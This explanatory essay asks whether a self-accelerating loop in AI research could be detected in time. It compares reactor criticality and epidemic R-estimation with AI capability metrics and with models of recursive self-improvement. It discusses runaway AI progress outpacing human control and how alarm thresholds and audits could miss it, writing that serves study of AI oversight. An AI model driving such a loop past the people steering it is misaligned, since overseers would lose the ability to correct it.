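# Whether a Self-Accelerating Loop in AI Development Can Be Detected Early

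## Feedback loops, runaway growth and the meaning of early warning

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to develop more capable AI systems, which then help more. The idea dates from the 1960s but stayed theoretical for decades, because people did all the work of building AI. AI now does some of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase. If each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one, progress could accelerate until the people who are supposed to steer it can't keep up. Recognising this in time is a detection problem, and engineers, epidemiologists, economists and ecologists have all dealt with versions of it.

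### Feedback and loop strength

In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as an input and changes its later output. Some loops damp change. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm, so the temperature dips when someone opens a window and then recovers. Other loops amplify it. If a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker, it picks up a faint hum, the amplifier makes the hum louder, the louder hum enters the microphone, and within a second the sound is painfully loud.

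The same microphone is harmless at low volume because a cough comes back fainter on each trip and dies away. The two cases differ in loop strength, which is how much further improvement (or noise, or infection) one unit causes in one trip round the loop.

A feedback loop can amplify an improvement without running away. Suppose an improvement of 1 leads to a further improvement of 0.8, which leads to one of 0.64, then 0.51, and so on. The loop's strength, meaning the ratio of each improvement to the one before, is 0.8, and the total approaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. At a strength of 0.95 the total approaches 20, and at 0.99 it approaches 100. At a strength of 1.2, the further improvements grow, from 1.2 to 1.44 to 1.73 and so on. The tenth adds about 6, which brings the total to just over 32, and the total keeps growing without limit.

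### Three kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time is constant. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The three columns below all start at 100 and reach 200 after two years. After that, the exponential column keeps doubling every two years, while each doubling in the hyperbolic column takes a fifth less time than the one before.

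| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 141 | 139 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 250 | 283 | 303 |
| 4 | 300 | 400 | 489 |
| 6 | 400 | 800 | 1,720 |
| 8 | 500 | 1,600 | 14,800 |
| 9 | 550 | 2,260 | 128,000 |
| 10 | 600 | 3,200 | infinite |

The hyperbolic doublings take 2 years, then 1.6, then 1.28. Each term is 0.8 times the one before, as in the 0.8 loop, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly 10 years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so by then the process must have hit a limit or turned into something the formula no longer describes.

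The exponential and hyperbolic columns stay within 7 percent of each other for the first three years and do not differ by a factor of two until about year six. Real data are noisier, and when the research group Epoch AI fitted eight curves to measures of AI capability for *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), several faster-than-linear shapes fit about equally well.

### The loop in AI research

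*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI version of this feedback loop. Researchers find better algorithms, which raise algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. The computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026. Higher efficiency, together with training hardware, produces a more capable model. Researchers then use that model in the next round of research to write training code, run experiments and suggest changes. Some of these changes raise efficiency again, which closes the loop.

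People are still part of the AI development loop. As of mid-2026, Anthropic described its staff as better than Claude at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. The loop's strength is the product of how much efficiency adds to capability and how much capability adds to the rate of discovery, so the loop is weak if either link is weak.

A slower loop runs through deployment. A better model earns more money, which buys more chips for training, experiments and running more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening within single companies, though they expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the algorithmic one. This loop complicates detection because an upward bend in a capability curve looks the same whichever loop causes it.

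*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the classic statement of where such a loop might lead. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

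Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his argument shows that each machine could improve on the last but not by how much. If every step is 0.8 times the size of the one before, the machines keep improving, but their total gain never exceeds five times the first step. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same objection in economic terms, arguing that ideas may become harder to find or that the loop may run short of an input it needs. Good expected a period before the explosion when people and machines would do the best intellectual work in close partnership, and an early warning would have to come from that period.

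### Four things that go by one name

People use "recursive self-improvement" loosely, and evidence for a modest version of it often gets taken as evidence for a dramatic one.

Fast progress is the most visible sign of a self-accelerating loop and the least informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the speedup, but speed alone does not establish a loop, since a company can also go faster by hiring people and buying chips.

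Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean full automation of research, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for runaway growth. Progress could slow even with machines doing all the research, if good ideas became scarcer faster than the machines improved. And a loop that still included humans could exceed a strength of one, the threshold for runaway growth.

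Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as staff and computing hardware, stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop as the percentage by which the rate of further improvement rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. Below 1 percent, growth continues, but its percentage rate keeps falling. At exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential, and above that its percentage rate rises. By this measure, the linear column in the table has a strength of 0, the exponential column 1 and the hyperbolic column about 1.3. The researchers' rough estimate for AI in 2026 is below 1, though it is rising.

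In the strict sense, an explosion means that capability goes to infinity in finite time, which requires the loop to stay strong indefinitely. The loop may well weaken as improvements run into limits. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50 percent efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. A loop that weakened in this way would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. A spurt could still carry AI a long way past what its developers know how to control, so a useful detector has to look for acceleration, whether or not capability would ever go to infinity.

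### Two measures of capability

All of this presupposes that someone can measure capability, and most of the public evidence rests on two numbers.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many tests into one score, 41 of them in Epoch AI's *Overview*. It borrows a method from school examinations, where not every pupil sits the same paper. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

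1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI puzzles are about equally hard, but going from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and excludes models with fewer than four informative scores.

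The index's points have no meaning by themselves. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks and that a model that excels in one narrow area may score low. A more fundamental problem, according to Lewis (2026) in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, is that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, much as with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This matters more for detecting acceleration than for most uses of the index. Ranking models requires only that a higher score be better, but a claim of acceleration requires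 that a point represent the same gain in capability in 2026 as in 2023.

Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, built on hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Its scores cannot be compared with the public scores, according to the wiki entry *Epoch AI*.

METR's time horizon is well known partly because it is measured in hours. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR paid skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and used the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then ran each AI agent six times per task and fitted a curve of success against task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It does not measure how long an AI can work alone, and an AI does not succeed at every task shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of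 the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third on every run and failed another third on every run.

Estimates of a model's horizon have wide error bars. Writing for METR in 2026, one of the method's main authors puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The main limit was a shortage of long tasks. METR noted in March 2026 that the suite had about 230 tasks and none above 30 hours, and by May it was calling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

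The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual values. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent. That is encouraging for detecting a change of pace. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Steady gains in ability would therefore make the horizon grow in a burst while models crossed that range.

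The horizon mostly leaves out judgement, because its tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them. Real research is seldom like that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. One asked models to design new AI evaluations. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. So a rising horizon may overstate how much AI adds to research. The ECI could understate it, since the loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, and a broad average would dilute a surge in those.

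### What makes a warning early

A warning is early if it arrives while action can still change the outcome. Its lead time is the time between the warning and the point when action no longer helps. A false alarm is a warning given when no runaway growth is developing. A miss is runaway growth that occurs with no warning, or with one that comes too late to use.

Lowering an alarm threshold, the value of the indicator at which a stated action is due, gives earlier warning but more false alarms, as the table of growth curves can show. Suppose growth follows the hyperbolic column, control becomes impossible in year eight, and a halt takes a year to organise. If the threshold is twice the exponential forecast, the alarm sounds around year six, which leaves time to spare. A threshold 20 percent above the forecast would give four years' warning, but an indicator that can be wrong by a factor of two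 will cross it by chance even when growth is merely exponential. A threshold of ten times the forecast would nearly eliminate chance crossings, but the alarm would not sound until just after year eight, when control is already impossible.

Nobody has a record of past AI runaways from which to count false alarms and misses, so the case for any indicator has to rest on theory and on experience with other systems. There are four competing views on early warning. One is to measure the strength of the loop directly, as reactor operators and epidemiologists do, and to act before it reaches one, the threshold for self-sustaining growth. Another is to look for doubling times that keep shrinking. Some ecologists watch fluctuations, because a system close to a tipping point recovers ever more slowly from small disturbances. Sceptics of all three expect any warning to come too late or be too ambiguous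 to act on.

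## Measuring a loop before it runs away: nuclear reactors and epidemics

Reactor operators can measure how close a chain reaction is to sustaining itself while it is still dying out. Enrico Fermi's group did this in Chicago in 1942, in the weeks before the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Their measurements remain the strongest precedent for detecting a runaway process in advance. Epidemiologists measure the same quantity in outbreaks, though with worse data and usually later.

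### Counting neutrons below the threshold

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and usually two or three more neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, and the rest escape or are absorbed by material that doesn't split. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines k, the multiplication factor, as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. This ratio is the loop strength of a chain reaction. A reactor is subcritical if k is below 1, critical if it is exactly 1 and supercritical if it is above 1.

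A subcritical reactor still contains neutrons, because uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own and operators often add a separate neutron source. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993), a training handbook from the US Department of Energy, gives the example of a reactor with a k of 0.6 and a source of 100 neutrons per generation. Each batch of 100 leads to 60 more, then 36, then 22. After about ten generations the total settles at 250 neutrons, made up of the newest 100 and the descendants of earlier batches. In general,

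neutron level = source / (1 − k)

This is the same sum that limited a loop of strength 0.8 to five times its first improvement.

With the same source, a k of 0.90 gives 1,000 neutrons and a k of 0.95 gives 2,000. The level grows without limit as k approaches 1, so no particular count marks the point at which the reactor becomes critical. The inverse of the count is more useful because it is proportional to 1 − k. It halves when k rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and falls to zero when k reaches 1.

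Suppose an operator pulls a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, 10 centimetres out of the reactor and sees the count double. If each centimetre adds the same amount to k, the reactor will go critical when the rod has been pulled out about 10 centimetres more. The operator doesn't need to know k or the strength of the source, because only the ratio between the two counts matters.

DOE's handbook includes a set of practice readings. The last column below shows where a straight line through the two latest inverse counts would reach zero.

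| Rod withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | Inverse count (start = 1) | Forecast critical position (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.91 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.75 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.58 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.42 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.26 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.10 | 13.2 |

At 4 inches the count is only a third higher than at the start, but the forecast is already right to within a fraction of an inch. The forecast at 2 inches is far too high, which is dangerous because the reactor would go critical before the operator expected it to. A control rod has little effect near either end of its travel, so the first 2 inches add less to k than the next 2. Extrapolation works only if the operator's steps have roughly equal effects, or if the operator can correct for the difference.

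The operator also has to wait after each step. The neutron level usually takes a minute or two to settle, and longer as k approaches 1, because each chain of fissions takes longer to die out. An operator who withdraws the rod too quickly will read a count that is still rising and conclude the reactor is further from critical than it is.

### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's group built Chicago Pile-1 in a squash court under the stands of a sports ground. It was a pile of graphite bricks, with lumps of uranium or uranium oxide in alternate layers. Each new layer raised k, because a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface.

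Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) describes how the group followed the pile's approach to criticality. The neutron source was the uranium itself, which emits neutrons spontaneously. A counter inside the pile gave frequent readings. Every night the physicists also left a piece of indium foil near the centre, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its activity in the morning. The foil's activity rose from 42 counts per minute at layer 15 to 12,400 at layer 54.

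Part of that rise came from the pile's size. Even if the material had been barely good enough to sustain a chain reaction in an infinite pile, the activity at the centre would have grown with the square of the radius. Fermi therefore divided the squared radius by the activity, which gave an inverse count corrected for size. This figure was 390 at layer 15, 229 at layer 29, 98 at layer 41, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. Extrapolating these values gave zero at about layer 56.

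The points do not lie exactly on a straight line. A line through the values for layers 15 and 29 reaches zero at layer 49. Redrawing the line through the two latest values gives a forecast of layer 51 once layer 41 is in place, layer 55 after layer 51, and layer 56 after layer 54. The early forecasts were several layers too low, which is the safe direction, and they improved as the pile grew.

The forecast from theory was much worse. Fermi's group had planned a sphere of about 75 layers. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the atomic bomb project, says that the design was deliberately generous, but also that experiments on smaller assemblies had led the physicists to underestimate the multiplication factor. If they had followed the plan without counting neutrons, they would have passed the critical layer without noticing.

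They also guarded against an error in the forecast. Well before layer 56, they put strips of cadmium, a strong absorber of neutrons, into slots in the pile. Any one strip was enough to keep the pile subcritical. Once a day they took the strips out, checked the neutron level and put them back. On 1 December, after workers had laid the last layer, the physicists Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson measured the activity again. According to *Computations Forecast Success*, they were certain that the pile would sustain itself once the strips came out.

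It did so the next day. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006 and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. The group let the power reach about half a watt, and then the automatic safety system shut the pile down.

### Delayed neutrons

One doubling a minute is slow for a chain reaction. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, leave a splitting nucleus almost at once. The time from one generation of prompt neutrons to the next depends on the reactor, but 0.0001 seconds is a reasonable figure for illustration. At a k of 1.001, prompt neutrons alone would raise the power by 0.1 percent every 0.0001 seconds. The power would multiply by about 2.7 in a tenth of a second and by about 22,000 in a second, which is too fast for any operator to control.

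Reactors can be controlled because a few neutrons are released late. Some fragments of split nuclei release a neutron only when they decay, with half-lives of 0.23 to 55.6 seconds. In uranium-235 these delayed neutrons make up only 0.65 percent of the total, but their average delay is about 13 seconds. They raise the average time between neutron generations from 0.0001 to about 0.08 seconds.

*Supplement to Chapter 8 of Reactor Theory Fundamentals* (2004) compares the fragments to water in a tank. In its simplified example, the tank supplies 100 delayed neutrons in every prompt generation. Raising that supply to 101 requires another 10,000 fragments, which take time to build up. Until they do, the power can't rise much.

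The reactor period is the time the power takes to multiply by e. For small values of k above 1, DOE gives it as

period = (β − ρ) / (λρ)

where β is the share of delayed neutrons, λ is the rate at which the fragments decay, and ρ, the reactivity, is (k − 1)/k. With DOE's example values of 0.0070 for β and 0.1 per second for λ, a k of 1.001 gives a period of about 60 seconds, against a tenth of a second for prompt neutrons alone.

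| k | Period with prompt neutrons only | Period with delayed neutrons |
|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.1 s | 60 s |
| 1.0025 | 0.04 s | 18 s |
| 1.005 | 0.02 s | 4 s |
| 1.010 | 0.01 s | 0.03 s |

The protection disappears between the last two rows. Once k exceeds about 1.007, a point engineers call prompt criticality, prompt neutrons can sustain the growth without the delayed ones. The timescale then shifts from seconds to small fractions of a second, although DOE points out that nothing dramatic happens to the neutrons themselves. Operators cross k = 1 every time they start a reactor, but they stay far away from prompt criticality.

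### Automatic shutdown and the SL-1 accident

A period meter shows how fast a reactor's power is growing, whatever its level. It measures how steeply the logarithm of the neutron signal rises. It gives early warning because a dangerously short period is visible while the power is still low. A safety system can shut the reactor down when the period becomes too short or the power too high.

Chicago Pile-1 had a simple version that responded to the power level. Electromagnets controlled the catches that held the safety rods outside the pile. If any of three detectors registered too many neutrons, it broke a circuit called the "SCRAM" line. The catches then opened and weights pulled the rods in. This took about two seconds, during which the intensity, doubling every minute, rose by only about 2 percent.

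SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, lost that margin on 3 January 1961, while a crew of three was finishing maintenance. According to an Idaho National Laboratory history, investigators concluded that one of the men pulled the central control rod out by hand while trying to reconnect it to its drive mechanism. The rod had a history of sticking. All three men died. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which published the investigators' report, called it the country's first fatal power reactor accident.

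The SL-1 reactor would go critical with its central rod about 16.7 inches out and prompt critical at 20 inches, according to Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident*. Little more than 3 inches separated a normal start from an explosion. General Electric's *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 thru July 1962* found the rod jammed at the 20-inch position and concluded that someone pulling it out by hand could explain the evidence. The power surge drove water upwards with pressures of up to 10,000 pounds per square inch, and the reactor vessel jumped about 9 feet.

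What is Nuclear's *The SL-1 disaster* puts the reactor period at 4 milliseconds and the peak power at about 20 gigawatts. At that rate, power climbs from 1 watt to 20 gigawatts in less than a tenth of a second. Even a perfect period meter wouldn't have saved the crew, because safety rods that needed two seconds would have come far too late, and SL-1's other rods were already fully inserted.

Measuring k gives early warning only if k changes slowly compared with the time needed to respond. The physicists at Chicago ensured this by adding one layer at a time, whereas a single pull on a rod at SL-1 used up the whole margin. The Atomic Energy Commission drew a lesson about design from SL-1, and one of its commissioners told Congress that future reactors would not be able to go critical through the movement of a single control rod, according to a separate INL history.

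### The reproduction number

The equivalent of k in an epidemic is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Health authorities try to push R below 1 and can track it to see whether their measures are working.

An outbreak's growth rate depends on both R and how long each round of infection takes, so the growth rate alone does not determine R. A weak loop with short rounds can grow as fast as a strong loop with long ones. Suppose cases double every week and, for simplicity, that everyone with a given disease passes it on after the same interval. R would then be 1.3 for influenza, with an interval of 2.6 days; 2.3 for SARS, with an interval of 8.4 days; and 9.2 for smallpox, with an interval of 22.4 days.

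The standard method for estimating R as an outbreak unfolds comes from Cori, Ferguson and colleagues (2013), in *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics*. It divides today's new infections by the total infectiousness of everyone who caught the disease earlier:

R = I(t) / [w(1) × I(t − 1) + w(2) × I(t − 2) + …]

Here I(t) is the number of new infections on day t, and w(s) is the share of a person's infectiousness that falls s days after infection. Suppose half of it falls on the first day, 30 percent on the second and 20 percent on the third. If there were 100, 120 and then 150 new infections over the last three days, total infectiousness today is 0.5 × 150 + 0.3 × 120 + 0.2 × 100 = 131. If 180 people become infected today, R is 180/131, or about 1.4.

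Nobody sees the moment of infection, so epidemiologists usually count cases by when symptoms begin. They then replace w with the distribution of the serial interval, the time between the onset of symptoms in one person and in someone they infect.

Cori and colleagues tried the method on five historical outbreaks. In Hong Kong's 2003 SARS outbreak, R fell below 1 soon after the peak, while daily cases were still high. R tracks changes in transmission sooner than the case count does. But it is an average, and a few people can dominate it. R in Hong Kong had reached 12.2 in the third week and peaked again at 2.6 in the sixth, both times when a single superspreading event infected many people.

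The 1972 smallpox outbreak in Kosovo shows how limited the method is early in an outbreak. There were few cases and the time between them was long, so Cori and colleagues could not sensibly estimate R until about four weeks after the first case. Their estimate was then 3.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.8 to 9.3. Because that interval included values below 1, it did not establish that the outbreak was growing. By the middle of the sixth week the estimate was 23.9, and the whole interval was far above 1.

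More data would have narrowed the range, but collecting it takes time. In the Baltimore influenza outbreak of 1918, estimates of R from single days fluctuated too much to show a trend. Averaging over four weeks produced a smooth line but delayed the point at which R appeared to fall below 1. A one-week window was a reasonable compromise. The same tradeoff between false alarms and lost lead time applies to any detector that has to average out noise.

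### Reporting delays and changes in testing

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments and the public saw estimates of R in real time. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* (Gostic, McGough and colleagues, 2020) tested the main estimation methods on simulated epidemics, where the true value was known. In the simulations, R started at 2.0, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 1.15. The method of Cori and colleagues followed these changes accurately when it was given every infection on the day it happened.

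Real case counts arrive late. An infected person takes days to develop symptoms, more days to get a test and still more to appear in the statistics, so today's figures describe the transmission of a week or two ago. The newest figures are also incomplete. If infections are steady at 1,000 a day but only 600 of the latest day's have been reported, a naive calculation gives an R of 0.6, and a stable epidemic seems to be collapsing. In a growing epidemic, the same error can hide the growth when a warning would be most valuable.

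Statisticians can correct for these delays if they know the typical length. They can also report R only up to the last date with complete data, but that loses some of the warning time. Death counts are more reliable than counts of positive tests, but Gostic and colleagues note that deaths lag by another two to three weeks.

Changes in testing are harder to deal with. If testing always finds one infection in ten, that fraction cancels out of the ratio and the estimate of R stays correct. But if infections are steady at 1,000 a day and testing doubles, so that it finds 200 of them instead of 100, the estimate jumps to 2 on the first day, although transmission hasn't changed. The estimate returns to 1 only after the earlier, lower counts have dropped out of the sum. During the pandemic, the supply of tests, the rules about who could have one and people's interest in getting one all changed repeatedly.

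The published ranges of uncertainty did not account for this problem. Gostic and colleagues point out that the usual methods assume every infection appears in the data, so the ranges are too narrow whenever some are missing. They recommend testing a fixed group of people under fixed rules, so that the measurement stays the same as the epidemic changes. *Real-time estimation of the epidemic reproduction number* (Nash, Nouvellet and Cori, 2022) reviewed how researchers had used the method and surveyed some of its users, and also found that the quality of the case data was among the main problems.

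If researchers get the interval between infections wrong, they can badly misjudge a high R, but their error will be small when R is close to the threshold of 1. When infections are steady, today's number equals any weighted average of earlier ones, so researchers get an R of 1 whatever interval they assume. Epidemiologists can therefore often tell whether an outbreak is growing even when they can't say how strongly. This helps in judging whether a loop has crossed its threshold, provided the share of infections in the data stays constant.

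### What made the measurements possible

Some researchers have proposed a reproduction number for AI research. How much warning it could give depends on how far AI research shares the features that made k measurable in reactors and R measurable in epidemics.

Physicists knew the mechanism before they built the pile. Neutrons split nuclei, which release more neutrons, so physicists knew to count neutrons and could derive the 1/(1 − k) rule without watching a reactor run away. This is why they could locate the threshold from a few readings taken far below it. Fermi's group had the right equation but the wrong value for the multiplication factor, and used the readings to correct it. Epidemiologists also know their mechanism, and they can measure how long a round of infection takes by tracing contacts.

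The physicists could also safely run tests below the threshold, adding a layer to the pile and measuring the rise in the neutron count. Epidemiologists seldom have this chance, because R is usually above 1 by the time there are enough cases to count. The exception is a disease that keeps arriving from animals or from abroad and keeps dying out. Each arrival then leads to 1/(1 − R) cases on average, including itself, so if the average cluster grows from two cases to five, R has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. Health authorities can see R approaching 1 before a large outbreak begins.

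Speed also mattered, because a slow loop leaves more time to respond but provides very few observations on which to base a decision. A chain reaction goes through more than a thousand generations, even allowing for delayed neutrons, in the two minutes that a neutron count takes to settle. Cori and colleagues needed four weeks before they could estimate R for smallpox, which is little more than one generation of infections.

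Finally, Fermi's group had a shutdown method that it had tested many times. Reactor engineers have since also had failures to learn from. *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (2000) covers sixty accidental bursts of power. Public health has slower tools. In Kosovo, vaccination began on day 31 of the smallpox outbreak but did not reach 95 percent of the population until around day 70, when the outbreak had already been shrinking for almost three weeks.

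## Measuring the strength of the loop in AI research

In 2026, researchers proposed two equivalents of a reactor's k for AI research. Burtsev (2026) derived one from stability theory in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, and Cunningham and colleagues derived the other from the economics of growth. Both have a threshold of 1, and they are nearly the same number. Both are hard to estimate because nobody has properly measured how much a better AI model adds to research.

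### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev measures capability by the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. His variable x is the natural logarithm of the factor by which that cost has fallen, so x rises by about 0.01 when the cost falls by 1 percent and by 0.69 when it halves. Four quantities determine how a small advance affects later research.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| a | Recursive gain | How many percent more productive research would become after a 1 percent advance, if nothing got in the way |
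| χ | Transmitted fraction | The share of that gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next model |
| σ | Frontier hardening | How many percent less productive research becomes after the same advance, because the easier improvements are gone |
| τ | Delay | The time before the advance returns as better research |

The transmitted fraction, χ, is different from autonomy. It can be high in a laboratory where people quickly check and adopt the AI's work, and it is low for an AI that works alone if most of its output fails testing. It can also fall as output grows, if reviewers or test hardware can't keep up.

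Burtsev's equation for the speed of progress, v, is

v = b × f(x) × e^Φ

The baseline b depends on staff, money and hardware. The factor f(x) shrinks as x rises, at a rate set by σ. The help from AI, Φ, depends on capability a time τ earlier and grows by χa for each unit of x.

Suppose a company happens on a small improvement that puts it ahead of where it would otherwise have been, by an amount ξ. The remaining problems are now harder, which slows it by vσξ. Its AI is also better, which speeds it up by vχaξ, but only after the delay. The lead therefore changes at the rate

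dξ/dt = −vσ × ξ(t) + vχa × ξ(t − τ)

The lead grows if χa is larger than σ and fades if it is smaller. Burtsev calls the ratio of the two the recursive reproduction number:

R_AI = χa / σ

For example, suppose a 1 percent advance could make research 3 percent more productive, 40 percent of that gain is realized, and harder problems reduce productivity by 1 percent. Then R_AI is 0.4 × 3 / 1 = 1.2, and the loop is above its threshold.

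### Fast progress below the threshold, slow growth above it

Hiring researchers or buying chips raises v, which multiplies both terms of the equation. The company moves faster, but the balance between the terms stays the same, much as a stronger neutron source raises the count in a reactor without changing k. This is strictly true only in Burtsev's simplest model. Outside it, extra chips could also raise χ, by clearing a queue of experiments, or shorten τ.

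The reverse can happen too: a loop can cross its threshold while progress still looks ordinary. To find how fast a lead grows, Burtsev looks for solutions in which it grows at a constant rate λ. Close to the threshold, this gives approximately

λ = vσ(R_AI − 1) / (1 + vσ × R_AI × τ)

If R_AI is 1.2, vσ is 1 per year and the delay is half a year, then λ is 0.2/1.6, or 0.125 per year. A lead then grows by about 13 percent a year and doubles in about five and a half years. At an R_AI of 0.8, the same lead would shrink by about 13 percent a year. Total capability keeps rising in both cases, so a capability curve shows no kink where R_AI passes 1.

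In this example, doubling the research effort raises the lead's growth from 13 to about 20 percent a year. No amount of effort can raise it above 44 percent, because the lead can grow by a factor of at most 1.2 in each half-year cycle. The delay limits the speed of the loop, somewhat as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. A company could raise that limit by shortening its development cycle or by finding improvements that don't require training a new model.

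A loop can substantially change the outcome even if it stays below its threshold. Burtsev compared runs of his model with a baseline in which AI does not help with research and reaches general human-level ability in 24 years and superintelligence in 96. With a recursive gain of 0.5, R_AI never reached 1, yet AI reached superintelligence 22 years sooner. With a gain of 3, R_AI rose slightly above 1 but fell back well before AI reached human-level ability. AI reached that level after about 13 years and superintelligence after about 25. Burtsev chose the inputs to show different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts, but they suggest that an alarm set exactly at 1 would miss cases that matter.

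### The finite runway and the several laboratories

A loop above its threshold may not stay there. Burtsev assumes that each research paradigm has a limit, X, and that problems become harder as capability, x, approaches it. In his main example, hardening, σ, equals 2/(X − x), with X set to 1. It is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 20 at nine-tenths. If χa stayed at 5, R_AI would start at 2.5, fall to 1 at x = 0.6 and reach 0.25 at x = 0.9. The loop would therefore amplify improvements only until x reached 0.6.

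A breakthrough can suddenly increase the room left for improvement. If a new architecture raised the limit from 1 to 2 when x was 0.6, R_AI would jump from 1 to 3.5. Anyone extrapolating from its earlier slow decline would have had no warning. Fermi's group could rely on extrapolation because each layer of the pile added a modest, known amount, but advances in research need not come in such predictable steps.

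Laboratories also learn from one another by reading papers, hiring each other's staff and using each other's models. Suppose an improvement of 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further improvement of 0.7 at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory is well below the threshold on its own. But if both improve by 1, each then gains 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, a total of 1.1, which puts the pair above the threshold. For any number of laboratories, Burtsev puts these figures in a matrix and takes its largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which improvements eventually multiply each round.

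In one of his scenarios, three laboratories that are each below the threshold share improvements freely and take 2.8 years to get from human-level ability to superintelligence. Three secretive competitors, whose leader starts exactly at the threshold, take 6.1 years. The inputs are again illustrative, but the comparison shows a weakness in any audit of a single company, because auditors could correctly find that every laboratory is below the threshold and still miss a runaway in the industry as a whole.

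### From the Jones model to three measurable terms

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the rate of discovery depends on the number of researchers, L, and on the level of technology already reached, A, which here means algorithmic efficiency:

rate of discovery = L^λ × A^φ

The exponent φ is an elasticity, the percentage by which discovery speeds up when efficiency, A, rises by 1 percent. If φ is 0.5, quadrupling efficiency doubles the absolute rate of discovery, so the percentage growth rate halves. Growth then slows unless the number of researchers keeps increasing. Cunningham and colleagues note that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

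AI adds a second route from efficiency to discovery, through more capable models. The strength of this route is the product of its two links. Adding it to φ gives the total elasticity, and self-sustaining acceleration requires

φ + (response of discovery to capability × response of capability to efficiency) > 1

If φ is 0.4, the AI route has to contribute more than 0.6 for the total elasticity to exceed 1. With a contribution of 0.3, the total is 0.7, and progress would slow if staff and hardware stopped growing.

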